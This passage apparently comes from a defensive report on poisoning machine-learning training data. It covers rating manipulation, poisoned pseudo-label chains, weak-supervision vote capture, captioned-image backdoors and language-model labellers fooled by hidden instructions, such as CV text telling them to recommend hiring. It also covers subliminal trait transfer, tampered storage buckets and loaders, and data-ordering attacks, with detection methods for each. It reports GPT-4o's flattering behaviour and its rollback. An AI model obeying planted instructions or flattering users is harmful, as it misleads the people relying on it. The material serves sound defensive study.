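Holding feedback for a few days before training gives investigators time to find coordinated accounts and remove their ratings. This works only if the developer records which account supplied each rating. But the delay would make a spam filter slower to learn about new spam, and Cursor would lose much of the benefit of its five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the current version of the model because training on an older version's data is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour too far.

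Before releasing a retrained model, developers can test it on a trusted set of examples that users can't alter. Bursztein recommends including known attacks and normal content, and comparing the new and old models on the same traffic. These tests catch broad damage more easily than one false fact. In the false-fact experiment, scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

OpenAI's experience also shows why user approval is a poor substitute for a trusted test. The company tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users and judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had used in training. The users liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the model.

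OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Rollback is quick if the developer has kept a sound older model, but it also removes any improvements made since. The developer also has to remove the malicious ratings from the dataset, or the next training round may teach the same behaviour again. Frequent updates make it harder to choose a safe version. If a developer releases a version every five hours and discovers an attack after a week, it may have more than 30 versions to examine.

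## What happens when a machine assigns the labels?

Paying people to label data is slow and expensive, so many developers label it automatically. They may use the guesses of the model being trained, hand-written rules, the existing captions of web pictures, or a language model's answers. These labels depend on the item or on text and lists that outsiders can edit. Someone who can only add an unlabelled item, for example by posting a picture, may therefore be able to cause a wrong label without touching the labelling system.

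### Models that label their own training data

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with a large unlabelled collection. The model learns from the labelled examples, guesses labels for the rest and trains on its own guesses, known as pseudo-labels. In the version that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) describe in *FixMatch*, the model looks at a slightly altered copy of each picture, such as a mirror image, and gives every possible label a probability. It keeps its best guess only if:

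highest probability ≥ 0.95

The model then learns to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. With only 250 labelled pictures, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object.

The threshold removes uncertain guesses but not confident mistakes, and *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how an attacker can produce one. An attacker might want the model to label a particular photograph of a dog as a horse. Posting the photograph alone would not work, because the model would label it correctly. The attacker instead posts a series of pictures that starts with a horse from the labelled set and changes step by step into the dog. The model soon learns to label the horse correctly. The next picture is nearly identical, so the model gives it the same label and, once confident, trains on that label too. This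 repeats along the series until the model labels the dog as a horse.

Carlini tested three recent training methods on three picture datasets, making eight attempts with each combination he tried. The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when the chain made up 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures, and in 91% when it made up 0.5%. In CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 pictures, and in SVHN, a larger set of house numbers, it is about 600. The success rates on these two datasets were almost the same, which suggests that the chain's share of the unlabelled pictures matters more than its length, so a larger dataset needs a longer chain. This evidence is weak because the two datasets also contain different kinds of pictures.

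An attacker who doesn't know any of the labelled pictures has a harder task. When 1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, about half of these attempts gave the target the intended label, and the rest gave it a different wrong label.

More accurate training methods were easier to attack. Four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy, rarely learned the false label. Carlini suspects that the better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the poisoned examples. Adding hand-labelled examples often made attacks less successful. On CIFAR-10, increasing them from 40 to 4,000 reduced successful attacks on MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but attacks on FixMatch succeeded seven times in eight with either number.

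Attackers can also plant backdoors by adding a trigger to some unlabelled pictures and relying on the model to give them the intended pseudo-label. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) found two simple attacks of this type consistently effective. The attacker has to consider which pseudo-labels the pictures will probably receive and make the pictures' real contents hard to recognise, so that the model learns to rely on the trigger. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack that succeeded 97% of the time with 0.2% poisoned data and no knowledge of the labelled data.

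### Finding the chain

Carlini's main defence looks at how the model's guesses change during training. The guess for an ordinary picture responds to many other pictures, whereas the guess for a picture in the chain mostly follows its neighbours. After each round of training, the developer records how much every guess has changed. For any two pictures i and j, the developer then calculates:

score(i, j) = ‖changes in i − changes in j one round later‖²

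A low score means that j closely follows i. Carlini averaged each picture's scores with its five closest neighbours. In a typical run, clean pictures averaged about 0.02 and every poisoned picture scored below 0.0002. The method separated poisoned pictures from clean ones perfectly whenever the attack succeeded. When the attack failed, the method still found every poisoned picture but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

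The developer removes the flagged pictures and trains again, which doubles the training time. The clean pictures closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, so losing them does little harm. People can also review the flagged pictures much faster than they could label the whole collection, because they only need to decide whether each picture looks roughly like the right kind of object.

Such a review would catch crude blends of a horse and a dog. But Carlini also built chains with an image generator, which makes the intermediate pictures look more natural. This attack succeeded in nine of ten trials with 1% of the data poisoned. He expects future attacks to defeat his detection method as well.

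### Rules that vote

Weak supervision replaces hand labelling with many imperfect labelling functions, short programs that each vote for a label or abstain. Software then combines the votes. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter. One function votes "spam" if an email asks for a money transfer, and another votes "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contacts.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel*, a system that estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, without knowing the true labels. More accurate functions then get more weight. If functions make mistakes independently and both labels are equally common, the best weight is the log-odds of being right:

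weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Suppose one function looks up the sender in a public list of reputable companies, and the developer believes it is 90% accurate. Two others check the email's wording and links, and each is 70% accurate. The first has a weight of 2.20, and the others have 0.85 each, or about 1.7 together. A spammer who gets onto the list therefore wins the vote even when both other functions say "spam". In that case, the software would give "not spam" a probability of only 62%. A system like Snorkel passes this uncertainty on to the final model, so the bad label has less effect than a confident one. If the other two functions abstain, the probability rises to 90%.

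The developer could give every function one vote instead. The table compares the two methods, assuming that all three functions vote on every email.

| | Weighted votes | One vote each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels without an attack | 90% | about 87% |
| Labels decided by an attacker who controls the 90% function | 100% | 42% |
| Labels decided by an attacker who controls one 70% function | 0% | 34% |

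Giving every source an equal vote lowers accuracy by about three percentage points but prevents any one source from determining every label. It also makes the weaker sources worth attacking. Which method is safer depends on how well the developer can protect the best source.

### Sources that share a source

These calculations fail unless the functions make mistakes independently. If two independent functions are each right 70% of the time, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree (0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)). If both read the same list, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree, and one edit to the list changes both votes. Ratner and colleagues saw Snorkel's users write functions that drew on overlapping databases or searched for similar phrases.

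Shared sources do more harm when the software estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten functions, where five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. Software that assumes all ten are independent rates the identical five as 100% accurate and the others as 50%, so it gives the others a weight of zero. Someone who controls a database that several functions use could benefit from the same error.

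Snorkel can search for labeling functions that vote alike and correct for the overlap. This took 15 seconds for 100 functions and 10,000 items. But many tools and studies assume the functions are independent, according to Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*. When they copied one deliberately bad function up to ten times, the accuracy of earlier systems fell quickly.

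Their own system, WeaSEL, kept its accuracy. It trains the weights and the final model together, so it can discount functions whose votes don't fit the content of the items. In a second test, one function was always right and up to 2,000 others were copies of one that guessed at random. WeaSEL still learned the correct labels, while the earlier systems did no better than chance. But the researchers were mainly concerned with honest mistakes. They didn't test a list that an attacker had altered for one sender, which would look accurate almost everywhere else.

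Nobody seems to have published an attack on labelling functions. The closest work concerns crowd workers. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) attacks two methods that combine workers' numerical answers and reports substantially larger errors in the combined answers. One of its defences divides workers into groups, takes a weighted average in each and uses the median of those averages. This reduces the influence of a few dishonest workers, but a developer with only five labelling functions has too few to divide into useful groups.

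### Captions as labels

Large image collections often use the words beside a picture as its label, so whoever writes the web page also labels the picture. Contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists for a picture and its caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tests what an attacker could do by adding captioned pictures to the training data. To get one picture misclassified, the attacker pairs it with several captions that mention the wrong object. The captions need to vary because, if they were all the same, the model could learn an odd meaning for that caption instead of changing how it interprets the picture.

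With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, 40% of the models gave the targeted picture the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels. A backdoor attack needed more poisoned data, and with 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01%, it succeeded 50% of the time on pictures that carried a small patch. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

In a collection of 15 million pictures, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time. Five times as much poison in five times as much data was less effective, which suggests that clean data gave some protection. Souly and colleagues found almost no such protection against backdoors in language models. Part of the gap could be due to chance, because each success rate comes from only 32 trained models.

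Many dataset makers remove duplicate pictures, but Carlini and Terzis point out that this is meant to tidy the data and isn't a security control. Tiny changes to a picture or its caption can get past an exact-match check. Many older poison detectors don't help either, because they need a class label for each picture and caption data has none, as *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) notes. A developer could use a separately trained model to discard captions that don't fit their pictures, but this would also discard unusual, honest captions, and that model might have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

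### Instructions hidden in the item

A language model used as a labeller receives the developer's instructions and the item together as text, and may mistake part of the item for an instruction. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by placing malicious instructions in otherwise harmless material. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives the example of emails containing instructions for an automatic spam filter. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) studies a hidden line instructing the model to skip a multiple-choice question and give a chosen answer, and warns that students could hide something similar in their homework to get a good mark.

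*PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting hidden instructions to language models, found them in research papers, theses, blog posts and numerous CVs. Almost all of those in CVs were instructions to recommend hiring the applicant. The applicants were probably trying to influence recruiters' software, not training data. But if a developer has a language model rate CVs and trains the next model on the ratings, the hidden instructions can make those ratings false. Similarly, if a language model filters training data, a web page could contain a hidden instruction to keep the page.

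When a machine assigns the labels, whoever creates an item can put a trigger in it and also try to dictate its label, whereas a dishonest human labeler usually controls only the label.

Developers can tell the labelling model to treat the item only as data. Two studies that used language models to classify prompt-injection attacks took this precaution, since every item they labelled was likely to contain or imitate an instruction:

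- *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) told its model to treat the attack text as evidence and required answers in a fixed format. Ordinary code handled two of the features, such as whether the text was encoded.
- *SoK* (2026) told its model to treat each of 8,663 records strictly as data, and compared the model's labels with a human author's.

The warning is only text, so a model may fail to follow it. A fixed list of permitted answers limits the model to choosing a label, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Ordinary code doesn't take instructions from the item, though it can handle only simple features. Removing invisible text before labelling blocks hidden instructions but leaves visible ones.

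Agreement among several language models is a weaker check on a label than it appears. *INFUSE* (2026) used a panel of models to judge whether AI agents had obeyed injected instructions, and warns that the models' agreement shows consistency, not correctness, because models from different families may share a bias. Three people therefore labeled 219 of the cases without seeing the models' answers. The panel's agreement with the human consensus had a kappa of 0.918, compared with 0.851 among the people themselves. This is good evidence that the panel was reliable on that task, but little evidence that a panel would be reliable on a different one.

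The labelling model may also be corrupt before it labels any data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the labels. The trigger, such as a patch in each corner, needn't appear in any training image. The attacker has to work out suitable false labels in advance, which would be difficult for one worker who sees a few images but easier for someone who supplies the model that labels them all.

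### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models also write training data, including rewritten versions of web pages, and opinions planted in the original pages often survive the rewriting. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a less obvious way for one model to influence another, called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model, for instance, that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

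The original experiments used code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a format filter removed 23–38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining samples. An attacker might use the effect by publishing a synthetic dataset from a teacher with a harmful trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), ordinary checks of the data wouldn't catch the signal.

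But the attacker would probably need to know which model the developer planned to train, because the teacher and student in these experiments usually start as copies of the same model. Using a generator from an unrelated model family is therefore a sensible precaution, although it may be less capable.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. If so, developers who train all the weights may face little risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so it is hard to know whether LoRA explains the GPT results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work that found the effect brittle. In its own experiments with 30 traits, some traits passed on much better than others, and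 some groups of related traits tended to pass on together. Someone who tests a student for only one suspected trait could therefore miss a related one.

Altering the data doesn't reliably remove the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's number sequences with resampled ones that kept only part of the original information. In small models with 160 million parameters, the resampled sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect. Much of the signal may therefore lie in simple statistics, such as how often the teacher outputs certain numbers.

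The trait doesn't usually build up when each student becomes the next teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through repeated rounds and found that they generally weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing became worse, which might alert a tester.

Hadley and Gultepe suggest a possible way to audit training data. They gave a teacher model a trait by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers, to its internal activity. The gradients from the teacher's data, meaning the adjustments the data would make to a model during training, correlated with that vector. An auditor would presumably need a vector for the suspected trait, so the method seems better suited to checking for known dangers than to finding unexpected ones.

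A more direct test is to train a second student on data from a teacher without the trait and compare the two students. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses such a control to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of fine-tuning in general. A developer could run the same comparison with a small model before adopting a synthetic dataset, but would need comparable clean data and some idea of which behaviours to test.

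### Trusted labels and unrelated labellers

A small set of labels from trusted people gives an automatic system a sound starting point and a way to measure its mistakes. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that some defences also use trusted data to guide training. But, like gold questions for human workers, a small set reveals a fall in overall accuracy more easily than a few targeted changes.

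Developers are more likely to catch such changes if people review the items most likely to matter, such as those where one source overrode the others or where Carlini's method finds an unusually close chain. As with blind re-labelling, reviewers shouldn't see the machine's label. The review takes skilled people's time, and checking every item would remove the reason for automatic labelling.

Using several labellers makes it harder to corrupt the result, according to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). The labellers should depend on different information, for example a database, the wording of the item and a human judgement. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for errors in database-query benchmarks, combines several kinds of evidence like this. The average correlation between functions from different categories was only 0.081. A low correlation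 on ordinary data is encouraging, but it can't rule out a shared source that an attacker has yet to exploit.

Developers can also guard against sources whose mistakes reinforce one another. *Adversarial Label Learning* (2018) trains a model to perform well against the worst labels that are consistent with each source's estimated error rate. This method depends on reasonably good error estimates. If an attacker corrupts a source after the developer has measured it, the estimated error rate will be too low.

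Automatic labels are at least easy to replace. If the developer has kept every source's vote and the version of the list, model or instructions that produced it, the developer can remove a corrupted source and recalculate the labels.

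## How can data be altered in storage or on the way to training?

Once a large dataset has its labels, developers usually split it into files called shards and store them in a bucket, a named container for files at a cloud provider. When training begins, a cluster (a group of linked computers) copies the shards to a cache, faster storage close to the processors. A program called the loader opens the shards, shuffles the items and groups them into batches. The machines that run the model, called training workers, adjust it after each batch.

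Different people can change the data at each step:

| Step | Who can change the data | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Administrators, anyone with a write key or link, whoever re-registers a deleted bucket's name | Every later training run |
| Network or mirror | The mirror's operator, anyone on the route of an unencrypted download | Everyone who downloads that copy |
| Cache on a shared disk | Cluster administrators, other users and jobs with write permission | Runs on that cluster until someone refreshes the cache |
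| Loader | Authors of the loading code and its packages, anyone whose file exploits a fault in it | The items and their order in each run |
| Training worker | Whoever controls its operating system or the training job | That run |

One team rarely controls every step between storage and training. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) notes that different parties may run the disks, the storage software and the sampling code for a large model.

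### A sharing link with write permission

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a link in a public GitHub repository for downloading their image-recognition models. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token. These tokens let anyone with the link use a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, without logging in. A token's creator can limit it to reading a single file, but this one gave full control of the whole account, so anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete everything there.

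The account also held 38 terabytes of private files, including passwords, backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. The write permission was a greater danger to other developers than the leak. The models' file format was based on pickle, so an intruder could have replaced them with versions that ran malicious code. Wiz's summary describes the published files as training data, although the repository offered trained models. An intruder could have changed any dataset in the account as easily as the models.

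Microsoft (2023) confirmed that an employee had shared the link. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. By then the link had been public for almost three years.

Wiz reports no altered files. Microsoft said that the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, according to Fortune (2023). That statement doesn't settle whether the shared models stayed unchanged. Proving that they did could be difficult, because Azure doesn't record who creates such tokens and logs their use only if an administrator has turned on logging for that account, at extra cost. To cancel one of these tokens, an administrator has to replace the account's key, which also cancels every other token made with it.

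Microsoft has made the same mistake elsewhere. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes overly permissive tokens that would have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Windows utility.

Wiz recommends a separate storage account for public files, and tokens that administrators can cancel centrally or that expire within seven days. Short-lived links suit a transfer between two companies better than a public download, because a link printed in documentation would soon stop working. For public files, making the link read-only is more important.

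### Abandoned buckets

Deleting a storage bucket can also let a stranger control what other people download. On Amazon's S3 service, someone else could register a deleted bucket's name, and any program still using the old address would then download the new owner's files. An expired web domain creates a similar risk.

From November 2024, the security company watchTowr searched public code, documentation and software for such bucket names. Its *8 Million Requests Later* reports that it registered about 150 of them through Amazon's ordinary form. Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests, some from government and military networks. The project cost a little over $400. The requests were for software updates, complete virtual machines and configuration files, and watchTowr could have sent back any file it chose.

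One bucket received requests for an installer connected with Anaconda, which distributes Python software that many data scientists use. watchTowr couldn't tell whether Anaconda had ever owned the bucket or whether the name in the documentation was a typo. Another bucket had belonged to a project that removed its address from the documentation in March 2015, but it was still receiving requests more than nine years later.

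The study covered software, not datasets, so it doesn't show how many training sets have addresses that a stranger could register. But a training script that refers to a deleted bucket would be exposed in the same way.

Some requests came from apt and yum, programs that install software on Linux. Both check signatures on what they download, so watchTowr judged that it couldn't use those requests to install malicious software. Other computers downloaded unsigned programs without any check. One installation recipe for a Mac program contained an instruction to skip the hash check.

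Amazon has since made most of the 150 names unavailable. An organisation can protect its other old names by keeping the empty buckets. This costs little, but someone has to remember why the buckets exist so that they aren't deleted.

### Downloads, mirrors and caches

During an unencrypted download, anyone who controls a device on the route can replace the data. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's transfer protocol, prevents this and confirms that the user has reached the named server, but it can't confirm that the server holds the right files. watchTowr found a public script that used HTTPS to fetch a program from one of the abandoned buckets and checked nothing else, so it would have accepted a malicious file placed there.

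A mirror is a second server that carries copies of the same files, often to spread the load. Users may not know which mirror they have reached. watchTowr quotes a developer who updated HandBrake, a video converter, during three days when one of its download mirrors was serving an infected version. The other mirrors served clean copies, so someone who checked with another user might have found nothing wrong. A dataset's mirrors could differ in the same way, so users should get the expected hash from the original publisher rather than the mirror.

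Cached data can change after it has been checked and before it is used. Suppose a developer checks the shards when they arrive on Monday and then leaves them for three weeks on a disk that 50 researchers share. If all 50 can write to the directory, any of them can change a shard by accident, and an intruder needs only one of their passwords to change one deliberately. The loader may then read shards that differ from the ones the developer checked. A cache can also keep an old shard after the developer has corrected the original.

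OWASP recommends disk encryption for stored data. It protects against someone who steals the disk or copies its raw contents, but it doesn't stop a user with permission to open and save the files from altering them.

Software on the cluster usually runs with the permissions of the person or job that started it. Smith and Ingram describe a malicious package from late 2022 called torchtriton, the same name as a component used by test versions of PyTorch, a popular training framework. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, so it downloaded the malicious package instead of the real component. The package collected usernames, files and environment variables, which are settings that often include storage passwords. As in the Mercor breach, passwords stolen this way could also let an intruder change data.

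### Files that exploit the loader

A loader has to parse a shard before using it, turning the stored bytes into rows, text or images. A crafted file can exploit a flaw in the parser to run an attacker's code.

Apache Parquet is a table format that contains no code to run, but Wu (2025) announced in *CVE-2025-30065* that a module of its Java library could execute an attacker's code while reading a file's schema, the description of its columns. Versions up to 1.15.0 had the flaw, and 1.15.1 fixed it. Loaders that read Parquet with other software didn't have this flaw.

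MITRE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) classifies the problem as deserialisation of untrusted data. The parser rebuilds objects from a description in the file without checking that the description is safe. Pickle has a similar weakness by design, whereas in Parquet it was a bug that the maintainers could fix.

The Apache Parquet flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. To exploit it, an attacker has to get a vulnerable system to read a crafted file, according to the security company Endor Labs, cited in The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Apache Parquet Allows Remote Attackers to Execute Arbitrary Code*. That is a modest obstacle in a training pipeline, which reads files from outsiders. An assessment in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) listed no known exploitation.

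The damage a malicious file can do depends on the parser's permissions. If the parser runs under an account that can write to the main bucket, one file from one supplier could lead to changes in every other dataset there. Developers can instead parse new files on an isolated machine that can't write to the bucket, and inspect the results before copying them across. This takes extra time and storage, and the isolated machine must still be updated promptly.

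### Harm from the order of the data

An attacker who controls the loader or the disk can damage a model without changing any training item. Most models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model a little after each batch. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the model's current state, and therefore on the batches that came before.

Training on the same batches in a different order can produce a different model. For example, a model might have a single adjustable number, θ, that starts at 4. Batch A moves θ halfway towards 0, and batch B moves it halfway towards 10. Training on A and then B takes θ to 2 and then 6, while training on B and then A takes it to 7 and then 3.5.

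With a smaller learning rate η, each batch moves θ only a fraction η of the way, and the gap between the two results is 10η². It is 2.5 when η is 0.5 but only 0.001 when η is 0.01. Shumailov and colleagues give the general version for N batches:

final model ≈ start − η × Σ gⱼ + η² × Σ Hⱼgₖ (for every batch k that comes before batch j)

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the start, which gives the direction in which the batch adjusts the model, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches. Random shuffling normally keeps it from pushing the model consistently in a harmful direction, but an attacker arranges the batches so that it does.

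The attacker doesn't need access to the model. In the experiments, the attack code intercepted the data and used it to train a small substitute model. It recorded the items during the first epoch (one full pass through the data), then ranked them by how badly the substitute predicted them. In later epochs, it delivered them in a chosen order, such as easiest to hardest. It could rearrange whole batches or move items between batches.

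The table shows test accuracy on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a news article dataset, AGNews. The ranges cover four harmful orderings.

| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches rearranged | Items moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

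Moving items between batches did far more damage, because it can fill a batch with only easy or only hard items. The last column understates the harm to the image models, because they reached their best scores in the first epoch, before the attack started. Afterwards they did little better than guessing.

Rearranging whole batches had no clear effect on training with news articles. Its effect on training with images depended on the attacker reusing data recorded in the first epoch. When the attacker rearranged freshly sampled data in every epoch, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

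Even a short attack could do lasting harm. The researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 model only during its tenth epoch, then trained it normally. After one attack that rearranged whole batches, accuracy was still 3% lower at epoch 100.

The researchers also planted backdoors using only unaltered pictures. The attack code calculated how training on pictures with a trigger would adjust the model, then searched random batches of ordinary pictures for one that would adjust it similarly. With access to the model, the best result was a 91% success rate for a large, flag-like trigger, compared with over 99% when they put the trigger into the training data. Without access, it was 68%. Results varied widely between target labels, and a trigger made of white lines succeeded at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

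Results from later experiments differ on how much the order of training data matters. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose which 100 of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits a small network saw first, aiming to disable parts of it. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in normal training. Each result comes from a single run, and choosing the first 50 pictures did less harm than choosing the first 20, which suggests that chance accounts for some of these small differences.

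LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, found a much larger effect on an arithmetic task. A model that saw the examples in a new random order each epoch scored 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. With the same examples, two orders repeated every epoch led to 99.5% accuracy within 700 epochs, and another prevented learning altogether. But the training set covered only 0.3% of the possible inputs, and results from such a small, artificial task are weak evidence about ordinary training.

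None of these studies tested a large language model. Developers often train such a model on most of its data only once, which would leave little time for an attack that spends the first epoch recording. An insider who already had the dataset could rank it beforehand instead.

Someone with enough access to reorder data could often alter it instead, but reordering is harder to detect because every item remains genuine and every file still matches its hash.

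### Permissions and locked storage

The first control is to separate permission to write from permission to read. The software that brings in approved data needs to add shards to the bucket, but the training job only needs to read them and should save its models and temporary files elsewhere. An attacker who steals the training job's password then can't use it to alter the data in the bucket. OWASP suggests separate areas for data engineering and training, and notes that some engineers need to see training data without changing it. With this control, engineers can no longer fix a bad row themselves and have to send the correction through the approved process.

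The same rule applies to the cache. One account can fill it, and everybody else can have read-only access.

Versioned storage keeps the old copy whenever someone replaces a file, so a developer can restore a shard after an unwanted change. An intruder with full control might delete the old copies too. A write-once lock prevents this by blocking any overwrite or deletion of a file before a set date. The lock uses more space and can conflict with a duty to delete data. If a locked dataset turned out to contain illegal pictures, like those LAION-5B linked to, the developer would need a way to remove them. Anyone who can lift the lock for that purpose can also misuse that power, so two people should have to approve the change.

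### A signed manifest for four shards

A manifest is a list of the files in a dataset with their sizes and hashes. The developer signs it with a key stored outside the storage account, so an intruder who overwrites the whole bucket can't forge a new list.

A hash tree combines the shards' hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The example below uses a toy formula so that the arithmetic is easy to follow:

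combined hash = last two digits of (3 × left + 7 × right)

Suppose four shards have the hashes 12, 45, 78 and 36 when the developer signs the manifest. Someone later changes shard 3, and its hash changes from 78 to 21. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because anyone could find other files with the same two-digit hashes.

| Part of the tree | In the signed manifest | Recalculated at loading |
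|---|---|---|
| Root | 55 | 58 |
| Shards 1 and 2 combined | 51 | 51 |
| Shards 3 and 4 combined | 86 | 15 |
| Shard 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Shard 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Shard 3 | 78 | 21 |
| Shard 4 | 36 | 36 |

The loader first compares the roots, and 58 doesn't match 55. The left half still gives 51, so the change must be in the right half. There, shard 4 matches and shard 3 doesn't. The loader can stop, report shard 3 and fetch a clean copy from versioned storage.

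A plain list of four hashes would have located the change just as well. The tree is more useful when a worker loads only part of a large dataset. To check shard 3 against the signed root, a worker needs only two other hashes, those of shard 4 (36) and the first pair (51). With about a million shards, it would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, while the complete list would take more than 30 megabytes.

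The loader has to check the data as it reads it, using the same copy in memory that it then parses. If the loader checks a file and later opens it again from a shared disk, someone can change it in between. If an intruder adds a crafted file after signing, checking before parsing also keeps that file from reaching a faulty parser. Hashing everything uses some processing time, and a strict loader will interrupt an expensive training run because of one damaged disk block.

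The manifest should include a version number, and the training job's configuration should specify the required version. Otherwise an intruder could restore an older dataset along with its valid signature, such as one the developer withdrew because it contained poisoned data.

### What the manifest misses

Like any signature, the manifest can't reveal poisoning that happened before signing. If shard 3 already contained false labels then, its hash of 78 would have been computed from the poisoned shard, and every value in the tree would match at loading.

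The manifest also can't detect a harmful training order. The loader can verify all four shards, find the correct root, 55, and then send the items to the model from easiest to hardest. Listing the shards in a fixed order doesn't prevent this, because the loader shuffles the items after the check.

### Checking the order

Shuffling software starts from a number called a random seed, and the same software and seed produce the same order. If the developer records the seed and the software version, another machine can later recompute the order in which the model should have received the items. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness they use to choose batches came from.

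Tampered loading code can record one order and deliver another, so recording the seed isn't enough. The worker also needs to keep its own record of the items it receives, which takes little compute if it adds each item's number to a running hash that depends on the order. In the toy formula, item 1 followed by item 2 gives 17, and the reverse gives 13. The other machine calculates the same hash from the seed and compares the two.

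Counting how often each item appeared would catch the backdoor attack, which repeats some pictures and leaves others out, but not the attacks that use every item exactly once.

Exact comparison requires a fixed order, but on a large cluster the order of items can depend on which disk or machine responds fastest, and a restart after a crash can change it again. The developer has to either make the workers wait for their assigned items, which may slow training, or accept small differences and look only for large ones. An attacker who controls a worker's operating system can also falsify that worker's record.

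An insider who chooses the seed could try many seeds and keep the most harmful one, but would probably gain little, because random shuffles almost never produce orders as extreme as those in the experiments. Choosing the seed by a public method after signing the manifest would remove this opportunity.

### Access logs

A log of who wrote to each bucket and cache helps a developer trace how a shard changed and what else the same account changed. OWASP advises watching for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours, although an international team may not have shared office hours. A write to a dataset that should no longer change is a clearer warning.

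The log belongs in a separate account, since an intruder with full control of the storage could otherwise erase it. Developers also need to turn logging on before an incident and keep the records long enough to cover it. Microsoft's link stayed public for three years, and a log that goes back only 90 days would leave most of that period unexamined.

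## Can poisoned data be detected before or after training?

To find data that was poisoned before anyone hashed or signed it, a developer has to examine the content or a model trained on it. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious items before training, some limit the effect of unreliable items during training, and some test or repair the finished model.

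### A few hundred documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, enough for the gibberish backdoor. A detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It returns about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. In general:

share of flagged documents that are poisoned = (p × d) ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of documents that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In this example, only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Reading every flagged document at one a minute would take more than eight years of full-time work. In a fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones, the same detector would flag about 248 poisoned examples and only 10 clean ones.

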